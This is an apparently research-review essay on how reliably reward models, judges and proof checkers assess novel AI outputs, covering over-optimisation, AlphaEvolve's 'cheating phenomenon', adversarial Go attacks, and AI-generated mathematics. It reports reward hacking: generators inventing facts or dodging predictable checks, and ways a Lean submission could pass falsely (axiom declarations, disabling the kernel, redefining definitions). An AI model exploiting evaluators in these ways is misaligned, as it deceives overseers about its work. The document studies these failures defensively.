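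That type is an *implicit* reward model. The more common *explicit* type is the one Millidge had in mind, a language model with a small added layer. After the language model has read a prompt x and a response y, its internal state is a list of numbers h, and the added layer u turns this into the score ⟨u, h⟩, a weighted sum. An implicit reward model has no added layer. Its score is

β ln( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ),

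where π(y | x) is the probability that the model now gives response y to prompt x, π_ref(y | x) is the same probability before training, and β is a constant. A response therefore scores highly if training has made it more probable. Both types can train on the same pairs of better and worse responses, with the same loss. (Developers can also train reward models on single responses marked right or wrong, or on numerical ratings, and Liu and colleagues describe *process* reward models that score each step of a solution separately.)

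Explicit reward models usually generalise better to new material than implicit ones. Razin and colleagues proved that implicit models don't have to learn to produce good answers in order to recognise them, which some researchers had suspected was why they fall behind. An implicit reward model can score every correct response above every incorrect one, by a margin δ, even if its chance of producing a correct response has grown by no more than a factor of e^(δ/β). If δ equals β, a model that began with one chance in a trillion of solving a problem could end up with fewer than three in a trillion and still rank the responses perfectly. The theorem shows only that such a model is possible, but in the experiment with round trips, ordinary training came close to producing one.

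Implicit reward models turned out to be vulnerable to changes in wording. Razin and colleagues wrote four responses that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, then trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer the ones that agreed. Both kinds of model learned this perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the responses, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing.

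The mathematics of training explains the difference. Suppose the internal states stay fixed, and one training step teaches an explicit model to prefer a response with internal state h⁺ to one with internal state h⁻. Its score for some new response then changes in proportion to

⟨h_new, h⁺ − h⁻⟩,

which is positive if the new response's internal state is more closely aligned with the better response's than with the worse one's. In an implicit model, the change also depends on which words the responses share, and making one wording more probable can make another wording with the same meaning less probable.

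The formula also shows that an explicit reward model can judge something new only if its underlying language model already represents good new work as similar to good old work. Language models do this well for paraphrases, but they may not for a proof that uses a method nobody has used before. A reward model that handles new wording may also still struggle with a new subject. When Razin and colleagues trained both types on general chat and tested them on mathematics and code, the explicit models lost their advantage, and the implicit ones did as well or better.

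### Unfamiliar questions and unfamiliar responses

*A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* separated the effects of unfamiliar prompts from those of unfamiliar responses. The researchers took one small reward model trained on English texts and pairs of English summaries, and translated the texts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German. The calibration error in the last column is the average difference between the model's confidence and its accuracy.

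| Texts (prompts) | Summaries (responses) | Accuracy | Calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Guessing would give 50%, so translating the summaries removed about 30% of the model's advantage over guessing, and translating the texts removed about 9%. The 65.7% comes from translation, though Liu and colleagues attribute it to random changes of words. This makes the result better evidence, because a good summary is still good in French. But it covers only one small model from 2023, on one task.

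The researchers did use random words in a separate experiment, which is relevant to Millidge's rule of rejecting when unsure. They inserted, deleted or replaced a growing share of the words in the responses. When they changed only some of the words, the model's accuracy fell faster than its confidence, making it overconfident. When they changed most of them, its confidence collapsed too, and its calibration became better than on ordinary responses. The rule therefore protects much better against gibberish than against somewhat unusual responses, and a plausible but flawed design is more likely to be one of the latter. Replacing the prompts with random words did less damage than the researchers expected, which fits Xu, Dong and colleagues' finding that deleting the problem statement hardly affects reward models' scores.

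If the model's confidence is a poor warning, its reward scores might still help detect unfamiliar inputs. The researchers tried treating an input as unfamiliar when the reward model gave both responses low scores. Given one ordinary input and one with translated responses, this measure would pick out the translated one about 73% of the time, better than chance but not good enough to rely on.

Evaluators also lose accuracy when a different model generates the outputs. In their survey, Liu and colleagues note that Llama models tend to give shorter, more structured solutions than Qwen models. They report that in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, implicit reward models carried over to another model's responses less well than explicit ones, with drops in accuracy of up to 7%. A change of subject can reduce accuracy even more. According to the same survey,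 Zeng and colleagues found that a process reward model trained on mathematics still worked fairly well in physics and chemistry but much worse in psychology and history.

### Reasoning before scoring

Unlike these reward models, some evaluators write out their reasoning before they give a score. *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches in *critics*, which read a partly finished solution and predict how likely a particular generator is to reach the right answer from there. Critics that gave a number at once were about equally inaccurate at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Critics that reasoned first were more accurate at every size and improved as they grew. The researchers think this is because a network of fixed depth can do only so much computation in a single pass, and writing out intermediate steps lets it do more.

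Reasoning before scoring helped most on unfamiliar problems. Compared with a critic that scored at once, a critic that reasoned first had an average squared error 20% lower on problems like those in training, 39% lower on an easier set of mathematics problems, 52% lower on harder competition problems and 49% lower on graduate-level science questions. The larger reductions do not show that unfamiliar problems were harder for either critic to judge. The critic that scored at once had a smaller error on the competition problems than on the familiar ones, probably because the generator fails most competition problems, so a low estimate is usually close.

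Predicting whether a generator will succeed also differs from judging whether an answer is correct, because it requires knowledge of the generator. Shan and colleagues trained a small critic to predict success. GPT-5, which had no training for the task, had more than twice the critic's error, even when told the generator's size and average success rate. Liu and colleagues cite a test of correctness judgments by Khalifa and colleagues, in which evaluators picked one answer out of 32. On physics questions outside their training, the evaluator that reasoned first picked a correct answer about 73% of the time, compared with 64% for one that only gave scores. On programming problems, the figures were 66% and 62%. Reasoning seems to help when judging an answer requires working something out, as it usually does with a new proof or design.

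### From easy problems to hard ones

People can reliably mark easy work, so it would be very useful if evaluators trained on easy problems could judge hard ones. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) reported encouraging early results, but it tested how well models answered questions, not how well they judged answers. On hard questions, models trained on easy questions improved 70–100% as much as models trained on hard ones, though the benefit seemed to shrink when the gap in difficulty was large.

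Sun and colleagues applied the idea to judging in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024). They trained process reward models on the easier mathematics problems in a standard collection, levels 1 to 3, and used them to weight a vote among a generator's answers to harder problems. Liu and colleagues put the improvement over an unweighted vote at 8–10%. A generator trained with the evaluator's scores as rewards also did better than one trained to imitate solutions to the full set of problems, including the hard ones (34.0% against 31.4%). However, an evaluator can improve a vote while making many mistakes, as long as it tends to score right answers above wrong ones.

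More recent tests measure how well evaluators judge single steps. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 problems from mathematical olympiads held in 2024 or later. Mathematical experts marked all 1,860 steps. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a large process reward model, had scored 78.3 out of 100 on an older test of finding the first mistake in a solution, but it scored 37.3 on *Hard2Verify*.

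The problems were harder, the generators were stronger, most problems asked for more than a short final answer, and the experts counted a step as wrong if its author had not justified it. The last change may matter a great deal, because many process reward models learn to predict whether a step *could* lead to the right final answer, and an unjustified step easily can. People would call both standards "correctness", but an evaluator trained this way applies a different criterion from the experts, so some of its low score may have nothing to do with unfamiliar solutions.

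Pandit and colleagues tested 29 evaluators, and the weaker ones failed by marking nearly every step as correct. The published scores imply that GPT-4.1 accepted about 98% of the correct steps but caught only about 14% of the wrong ones. Davidson and colleagues found a milder version of this in smaller commercial models, which were better at accepting true statements than at rejecting false ones. Such evaluators err mostly by accepting wrong work, whereas Millidge expected them to be cautious. GPT-5 did much better, averaging 87% across correct and wrong steps, although some of the solutions it graded were its own.

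In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) changed one factor at a time. They had 15 language models solve more than 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and judge answers to them. On harder problems, the judges rejected more correct answers but were not consistently worse at catching wrong ones. The judges often solved the problem themselves and compared answers. On the hard problems, 39% of the false rejections contained a mistake in the judge's own solution. A judge that works this way can reliably check only what it can solve, so it loses the advantage of checking being easier than solving.

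Using a stronger generator hardly changed how often the judges accepted correct answers, but it made wrong answers much harder to catch. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from a small Llama model and only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak generators often contradict themselves, which is easy to notice, but strong ones may make an early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it. Most new work will probably come from strong generators, and their wrong answers will often be coherent enough to mislead an evaluator that looks for coherence.

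Better problem-solvers were usually better judges, but on hard mathematics problems the improvement stopped at an accuracy of about 65%. The strongest judge in the main experiments was GPT-4o, so that limit has probably risen since, as GPT-5's olympiad results suggest. A model can also judge solutions well while solving few problems itself. In tests by Liu and colleagues, GPT-4o solved only 18% of a set of mathematics and programming problems but correctly judged 75% of the mathematics solutions it was given. That was slightly better than some models that solved more than three times as many problems, though some of the solutions it judged were for easier problems.

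### What helps an evaluator carry over

Evaluators judge a new generator's work more accurately when they have been trained on work from several others. *Divergent Paths* (2026) describes an evaluator that reads the record of what an AI agent did and predicts whether the agent succeeded. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, it scored 0.795 on an unfamiliar agent after training on one other agent's work. Training on two raised the score to 0.835, close to the 0.86 it reached on familiar agents. All the agents did the same tasks, so the improvement came only from the variety of agents.

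The same evaluator did no better on unfamiliar benchmarks than a version without the training, and sometimes did worse, regardless of how many benchmarks its training had included. New tasks hurt its accuracy more than new responses did, whereas new prompts did little damage in the translation experiment. This is probably because the task is still to summarize when the text is in French, while a new benchmark changes what counts as success.

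Training an evaluator on more subjects does not reliably prepare it for a new one. *RM-OPD* (2026) studied reward models that reason before judging. After training on a mixture of three subjects, a model scored 58.1% on a chat test outside those subjects, slightly below its 59.4% before this training. Training a separate model on each subject and then combining what the models had learned raised the score to 61.0%, but the simple mixture did better on one test of creative writing.

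Another approach is to make the criterion explicit. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) does this for robots that learn what to reward from human demonstrations. A robot that has seen someone pack a paintbrush for an art class may learn to reward packing paintbrushes. Given new objects, a system that compares appearances may choose a dish scrubber, and one that compares names may choose a toothbrush. *GIFT* has a language model infer the purpose of the demonstration, such as "pack art supplies", and decide which new objects serve it. The reward function then treats modelling clay as if it were a paintbrush. In simulated tasks with more than 50 unfamiliar objects, *GIFT* was more accurate than the next best method at predicting which of two actions a person would prefer, by 7% in the simpler tasks and 20% in the more complex ones. The language model worked less well without the inferred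 purpose.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to applying a familiar criterion to an unfamiliar object, and it worked. But the modelling clay was unfamiliar only to the reward function. The language model had trained on plenty of text about clay, so it could easily classify it as an art supply. With a new kind of proof or machine, the hard part is deciding whether it serves the purpose, and stating the purpose more clearly does not help much with that.

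An evaluator is therefore most likely to stay accurate on unfamiliar outputs if it responds to meaning instead of wording, has an explicit criterion, was trained on outputs from several generators and can reason before giving a verdict. It also needs enough subject knowledge to follow the work, which Gowers lacked for the unit distance proof.

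## What happens when an evaluator guides the search for new artifacts?

Most of the tests so far gave evaluators ordinary outputs from some generator. Guiding a search is a harder task for an evaluator. The search uses its scores to keep the best-rated candidates or to train the generator to produce more like them, and so finds overrated candidates as well as good ones.

### Why the winner disappoints

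In an invented example, a research group has 500 candidate designs of a familiar kind and 500 of a novel kind. In both groups, the designs' true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the novel designs are neither better nor worse on average. The evaluator's score is the true value plus a random error that averages zero. The errors are much larger for the novel designs, which are unlike anything the evaluator trained on.

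| | Familiar designs | Novel designs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard deviation of true values | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation of errors | 0.5 | 3 |
| Standard deviation of scores | 1.12 | 3.16 |
| Highest score, on average | 3.4 | 9.6 |
| Average true value of that design | 2.7 | 1.0 |

The scores vary more than the true values because the errors add to the spread, which comes to √(1² + 0.5²) for familiar designs and √(1² + 3²) for novel ones. The highest of 500 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 3.04 standard deviations above the mean, and that gives the top scores. The last row uses a formula from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022). When the averages are zero, as here, it is

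expected true value = score × V / (V + E),

where V is the variance (the squared standard deviation) of the true values and E is the variance of the errors. A familiar design is worth 80% of its score on average, and a novel one only 10%.

The top novel design almost always wins, although it is worth much less than the familiar design it beats. This happens because the novel design with the highest score usually has a very large error in its favour, an effect decision analysts call the optimizer's curse. The evaluator is not biased towards novelty, since its errors average zero for both novel and familiar designs. The best novel design is probably worth about 3.0, but if the evaluator scored that design without error, about 84 other novel designs would still score higher. Even with just five novel designs alongside the 500 familiar ones, one of the five will win about half the time.

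Some of an evaluator's errors are harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a score that is always too high by the same amount, which still ranks every candidate correctly. Errors do damage when they vary between candidates, especially when they are largest among the candidates the search reaches.

### When the score rises and quality falls

Searching more designs within either group does no harm. With 500,000 novel designs instead of 500, the winner would score about 15 and be worth about 1.5. Quality falls when the search moves from the familiar group, where the winner is worth 2.7, to the novel one. A real search can make this move gradually, as the generator's outputs drift away from those the evaluator trained on. *Over-optimisation* is pursuing a score so hard that it keeps rising while true quality falls.

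Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in 2022 with models from the GPT-3 series. Human ratings were too expensive, so they treated the scores of a six-billion-parameter reward model as true quality. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, then optimised generators against the smaller models in two ways. *Best-of-n* draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. *Reinforcement learning* adjusts the generator so that high-scoring outputs become more likely.

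They expressed the amount of optimisation as a KL divergence, which measures how far the new distribution of outputs has moved from the original one. For best-of-n it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the change in true quality, R, closely followed

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

R(d) = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β differ between the two methods. Roughly, α is how much quality the search gains per unit of distance, and β is how quickly that gain shrinks. The best-of-n gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls back to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and its predictions were correct up to 60,000.

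Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their scores stayed useful for longer. Gao and colleagues think that random error, as in the invented example, lowers the gain from the start, and that the later fall comes mostly from outputs outside the reward model's training distribution. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a generator on preferences without a separate reward model.

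The same thing happens with newer models and with written criteria. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to answer medical questions. The reward came from a cheap judge, GPT-4o mini, which marked each answer against a *rubric*, a list of criteria for that question. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both marked answers to a separate set of questions. Both scores rose at first, but the score from Sonnet peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o mini kept rising to 72%.

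In a similar experiment on science questions, the score given by the stronger judge fell 21.5 points from its peak. The stronger judge also makes mistakes, but a constant bias could not have caused this fall. The problem occurred even though the criteria were spelled out and many were familiar, such as "uses clear language". Leaving a random selection of about half of each rubric out of the reward at every step reduced the fall to 16.4 points.

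Quality can also level off instead of falling. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen and Llama generators against small reward models, with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. By the end, 41% to 66% of the gain in score had no matching gain in quality, as measured by two larger reward models. Neither small reward model checked facts. Generators trained against the Qwen-based one invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in at least 97% of tests. Generators trained against the Llama-based one left most ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer. Both reward models had learned from the same pool of preferences, but they made different errors, and the generators learned to exploit the errors of the one they trained against.

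How far a search can usefully go depends on how much the evaluator has learned. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) models possible outputs as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the evaluator's training data as M comparisons between pairs of them. Those comparisons involve at most 2M outputs and provide no information about any others. In the simplest version of the model, the evaluator can do no better than pick the best of those 2M, which limits the average gain to about σ√(2 ln 2M). The KL divergence K sets another limit, σ√(2K).

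Since the lower limit applies, further search brings no gain once K is well above ln M. Best-of-n has a KL divergence of about ln n, so an evaluator trained on M comparisons can support a choice among roughly M outputs at most. In experiments that increased M from 600 to 300,000, the best quality the search could reach rose roughly in line with √(ln M), as the theory predicts, though a plain logarithm fitted nearly as well. This 500-fold increase in data only about doubles ln M, and with it the useful amount of search.

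*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) presents a more drastic theoretical result about objectives that judge an agent by outcomes. Under its assumptions, virtually any such objective leads to catastrophe if the agent is capable enough, but limiting the agent's capability by the right amount produces valuable outcomes.

### Leaky checkers

These failures can happen even when the criterion is precise. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, searches for mathematical objects by having a language model rewrite programs. A checking program scores each one's output, and the better programs become the starting points for the next round. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tested it on 67 problems. It rediscovered the best known solutions to most of them and improved on several.

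The researchers also saw what they call a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve exploited flaws in the scoring instead of solving the problem. Some checkers tested a condition only at selected points when it had to hold everywhere. Others relied on cheap language models, whose answers were sometimes wrong.

Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, but the checker tests it only at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function −sin²(10πx) passes because it equals zero at all eleven points, even though it is negative everywhere else. Hardly anyone would submit it by accident, but if negative values help the score, a search through millions of functions may well end up with something like it. AlphaEvolve searches on that scale because many of the programs it writes are themselves search methods, and a single one can examine millions of candidates.

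People who use AlphaEvolve spend some of their time closing such loopholes. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (Bérczi, 2026) recommends several short runs over one long one, partly because the user can repair the scoring between runs. Bérczi's checkers also scrambled the numbering of each test case in several ways and typically counted the lowest score. Renumbering the points of a graph does not change the graph, so a method that works for only one numbering is exploiting an arbitrary feature of the test.

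A formal checker is safer still because it does not rely on sampling. For one family of constructions, Georgiev and colleagues had a second AI system write a proof and a third translate it into Lean. This worked only when the proof was simple enough. For related constructions in four and five dimensions, they checked the proofs by hand.

### A blind spot in Go

The rules of the board game Go determine exactly who has won, and the best Go programs judge ordinary positions far better than any person. KataGo, the strongest publicly available program, combines a neural network that estimates its chance of winning with a search through possible moves. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker solely to beat KataGo. Go players capture stones by surrounding them. The attacker lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then captures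 the whole ring when KataGo fails to protect it. The attacker otherwise plays poorly and loses to most amateurs. Human experts have learned the trick and can use it to beat several superhuman programs.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). KataGo's developer had added ring positions to its training, which stopped the original attacker completely. The researchers also built their own version by alternating attack and defence for nine rounds. They then trained new attackers against each version. The table includes results for the undefended program, and its third column measures how much KataGo searched before each move.

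| KataGo's defence | Attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| None | Ring | 10 million | 72% |
| Ring positions in training (December 2023) | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training (December 2023) | Sacrificed stones | 512 | 91% |
| More attack positions in training (May 2024) | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring | 512 | 81% |
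| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring | 65,536 | 42% |

KataGo is superhuman at all of these settings. More search helped it, much as reasoning before a verdict helps a language model, but did not remove the blind spot. The attacker that won 81% of its games needed less than 5% of the computation used for the defence. Ring attacks also beat a different type of neural network. People find the variations on the ring about equally easy to handle, but KataGo did not apply what it had learned from one to the next. Tseng and colleagues suspect that programs that learn only by playing themselves learn a way of judging a group's safety that fails for rings.

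This is close to a worst case, because the attackers trained for a long time against one fixed program and could query its neural network about any position. But a search that keeps whatever scores highest will also tend to find an evaluator's blind spots, even when it has no hostile purpose, as in a search for a better engine.

### Restraining the search

Millidge's warning that a generator may find an evaluator's weak spots was about optimisation without *regularisation*, which is any restraint on the optimisation. A common restraint is a penalty on KL divergence, like the one Wang, Du and colleagues used. In the 2022 experiments, a KL penalty had much the same effect on true quality as stopping training early.

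A KL penalty discourages novelty as well as error. It depends only on how unlikely the output was, so it is as large for a brilliant proof as for an equally unlikely but worthless one that the evaluator overrates. If a generator originally produces a proof with probability q, making it produce that proof every time takes a KL divergence of ln(1/q), or about 21 for a proof with one chance in a billion. The largest best-of-n search in the 2022 experiments, with n = 60,000, reached about 10.

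Another remedy is to keep retraining the evaluator on the generator's latest outputs. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a reinforcement learning run into k stages, with a new reward model for each, should add βd ln k to the final quality. They assume that α and β stay the same throughout, which may be optimistic. The nine rounds of Go training used a similar approach, and they protected KataGo well against the attackers used in training but not against new ones.

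Developers can also have a better evaluator check some outputs during training and penalise those the ordinary evaluator overrated. Wang, Du and colleagues found that frequent checks with small penalties improved quality more than rare checks with large ones, even when the expected penalty was the same. When a fixed threshold decided which outputs to check, slightly more outputs than expected fell just below it. The researchers see this as a first sign that generators learn to avoid checks they can predict.

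### Not looking for the highest rating

The alignment researcher Alex Turner objected in 2022 to the assumption that an agent must look for whatever its evaluator rates highest. He imagines a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. If the boy cares about getting a high rating from her, he has a reason to look for ways to fool her, which he wouldn't have if he cared about working hard. In that case he might still misjudge what counts as hard work, but he wouldn't search for the cases where he would misjudge it most. Similarly, a system that wants to find a correct proof can use its sense of correctness to choose the next step, without searching every possible text for the one it would find most convincing.

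Turner makes a good point about how an agent makes its own plans, and it shows that the Go attackers are a poor model of an agent that wants the right thing. But it assumes that the agent does want the right thing, which is the action premise again. It also doesn't help when someone else selects the outputs. AlphaEvolve keeps the highest-scoring programs regardless of what the language model was trying to do when it wrote them, and reinforcement learning strengthens whatever scored well. Even if all 1,000 designs in the invented example had come from a perfectly honest generator, the research group would still have picked the wrong one.

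### Rejecting when unsure

Millidge's advice to assume the worst when unsure works better here. If the group subtracts three standard deviations of error from every score, the top familiar design's score drops from 3.4 to 1.9 and the top novel design's from 9.6 to 0.6. The familiar design then wins about six times out of seven.

The drawback is that the group rejects nearly all the good novel designs. Suppose it accepts any design whose reduced score is above zero, and compare a familiar design and a novel one that are both truly worth 2. The group accepts the familiar one unless its error is below −0.5, so it has an 84% chance of being accepted. The novel one needs an error of more than 7 in its favour, so its chance is about 1%. Around eleven of the 500 novel designs are worth 2 or more, and the group will probably reject all of them.

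If the group didn't realise that errors are larger for novel designs and assumed a standard deviation of 0.5 for both kinds, the top novel design would keep its score of 8.1 and win easily. Agents, like reward models, can fail to notice that a situation is unfamiliar. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes an agent that learned to play CoinRun, a simple video game, on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and kept running to the right. They tried several ways for the agent to recognise that something had changed and ask for help, but some of the more sophisticated ones did no better than asking at random.

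When stopping does little harm, an AI system can be more cautious and remain almost as helpful. Plaut also reports a test in which 12 language models were told to quit any of 144 simulated tasks if they could not rule out bad consequences. On scales from 0 to 3, their average safety score rose by 0.40 and their average helpfulness fell by only 0.03. But none of those tasks required finding something new, and a research system that quit whenever it could not rule out failure would discover very little. In a theoretical model by Liaw and Plaut, an agent starts with familiar situations and explores outwards as it learns. It always declines the least familiar situations, including any that would have turned out well.

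The group can avoid much of this loss if it can test designs instead of rejecting them. Suppose it tests the twenty highest-scoring novel designs closely enough to reduce the standard deviation of the error to 0.5, and keeps the best. That design will be worth about 2.3 on average, up from 1.0. If the group can test all 500, it will do as well as with the familiar designs. Tests like this are often possible for a program or a machine part, but the only informative test of a plan that affects a whole society may be to carry it out.

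## How well do AI systems judge the new mathematics they produce?

Mathematics is the fairest test of the argument because AI systems now write new proofs by the hundred, the standard for correctness hardly ever changes, and experts can usually settle who was right without anyone having to carry out the proof. A system can translate its proofs into a formal language for a checker to judge, or reread them in ordinary language, and its approval means something very different in each case.

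### What Lean checks

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis is about the zeta function, ζ(s), which equals 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … when the real part of s is greater than 1, and which extends naturally to every other complex number except 1. According to the hypothesis, every zero of this function other than −2, −4, −6 and so on has real part 1/2. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean code and a short note. Reading the code at one line per second would take more than six months without a break.

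A proof in Lean is an expression built out of smaller proofs. For example, Lean can combine a proof of "A implies B" with a proof of A to get a proof of B. Lean's core, the *kernel*, checks that A is exactly the same in both. The kernel's few other rules are just as mechanical, and it checks the last of 17 million lines in the same way as the first, however unusual the method. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) lists some of the theorems that now have formal proofs, including the four-colour theorem, for which Kempe gave a flawed proof in 1879.

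Novelty can still prevent a correct proof from reaching the kernel, the part of Lean that checks proofs. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, test AI models on open problems from Erdős's list and accept only Lean proofs. They point out that a model may find a correct argument but fail to formalise it, often because the argument uses standard results that nobody has yet added to Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics. The model then has to formalise those results itself, which may take more work than finding the argument did. Formal checking therefore causes false rejections of a sort, mostly in fields that Mathlib covers poorly.

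This obstacle is shrinking fast. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on AI and mathematics, reports that a Meta paper in May 2026 claimed to formalise 26 textbooks but was full of errors. In September a swarm of Anthropic's agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and experts concluded that the result was sound. By November Anthropic could do the same job in 30 hours. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that the model that found those ten results in August also wrote the Lean proofs for them.

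When an AI system writes the code, though, the code may pass without proving anything, much as AlphaEvolve's programs exploited flaws in their scoring. Adamczewski and Bloom describe several ways this could happen. A submission could declare the theorem as an axiom and then cite it, switch off the kernel, or redefine something in the statement. For example, redefining ζ(s) as the constant 1 would leave the function with no zeros and make the Riemann hypothesis trivially true.

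Adamczewski and Bloom guard against these tricks with a program called Comparator. It has a trusted copy of the statement and of every definition behind it, and it accepts only a proof of exactly that statement from Lean's three standard axioms. It also rechecks the whole proof with the kernel, ignoring any result from the model's own machine. People still have to trust the kernel, Comparator, and the sandbox that isolates the submission, and Lean has had a soundness bug, a flaw that can let a false statement through. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, concludes that Lean code provides important evidence, but that AI-written code needs tests before anyone relies on it.

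### Is it the right theorem?

Comparator can check that a submission proves the trusted statement, but someone has to make sure that statement expresses the intended problem. This is easy for the Riemann hypothesis, because the statement is one sentence about functions and numbers that mathematicians have used for well over a century. For 18 of the 68 conjectures in *FrontierMath Erdős*, software translated the problem into Lean, and Bloom, who runs the website that collects Erdős's problems, reviewed every translation.

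Some questions are too vague for a formal translation to be simply right or wrong. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project in which Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a proof-searching agent on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems. The agent resolved nine statements from seven problems, but only four of those problems were unambiguously solved. For the others, the agent had settled a variant, two parts out of three, or a question whose wording allowed several readings.

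That last problem was about the *density* of sets of whole numbers, which is the share of the numbers up to n that a set contains as n grows. For some sets, the share never settles on a single value. The upper density is then the highest value the share keeps returning to, and the lower density is the lowest. The agent proved that the answer is no if Erdős meant exact density and yes if he meant upper density. The question is still open for lower density. Lean correctly checked each statement it was given, but someone who knew the problem had to decide what the results meant for it.

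A similar doubt arose about a much more famous result, OpenAI's September 2026 proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under an outside force. The proof was published with about 230,000 lines of Lean. Hales includes it in his list of formalised theorems, but Liu notes a dispute over whether the formal statement matches the informal one. The formal statement has to define which forces are allowed, what counts as a solution, and what it means for a solution to break down. If it allowed the force itself to become infinite, to take a hypothetical flaw, infinite speeds would be unsurprising. Running Lean again can't settle such a disagreement, because both sides accept that the proof fits the formal statement.

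### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased internal model, giving mathematicians far more new proofs than they could referee. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

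In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) estimated that 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, but added that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Someone had begun checking a month later. According to a passage of Xena's post that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on Mastodon, 290 theorems have Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem.

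One of those papers is about Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra from 1960. The paper claims to prove the conjecture without restrictions, but the main theorem in the Lean code is only a corollary from partway through the paper. The corollary is itself impressive, and OpenAI never claimed that the code verified the full proof. The blog suggests that the company may have published some formalisations before they were finished. A reader who assumed that Lean had checked the main theorem of every paper that came with Lean code would be wrong about one time in eight.

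The papers without Lean code depended on judgments in ordinary language. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release, quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues." Within a day of the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error invalidated the argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. Fourteen more manuscripts needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues call normal for mathematics at this level.

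Seventeen known problems in 722 papers is weak evidence that the model, which judged much of its own work, did so reliably. OpenAI could correct only the mistakes that somebody had found, and nobody can referee hundreds of research papers in a few days. When a checking tool went through eleven of the papers, it found a mistake in every one.

### Looking for one mistake at a time

A model that writes good proofs does not necessarily judge them well. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey et al., 2026) cites an experiment by Luong and colleagues in which Gemini Deep Think, which won a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, graded olympiad proofs correctly only half the time. This gives some reason to doubt that judging a proof is easier than writing one. A possible explanation for the result is that a solver can choose an approach it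 understands, while a grader has to follow someone else's.

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, try to make the grader's job smaller with a tool called OSVerify. It uses much the same idea as Christiano's reply to Wentworth, that confirming a flaw is easier than finding one. A *proposer* reads the whole proof, splits it in two, splits the halves again, and lists possible errors in every piece. A *validator* then gets the full proof with one proposed error at a time and decides whether the error is real and, if so, whether it invalidates the proof. The validator checks each error 16 times, and OSVerify rejects the proof if enough of the checks on any single error find that it invalidates the proof.

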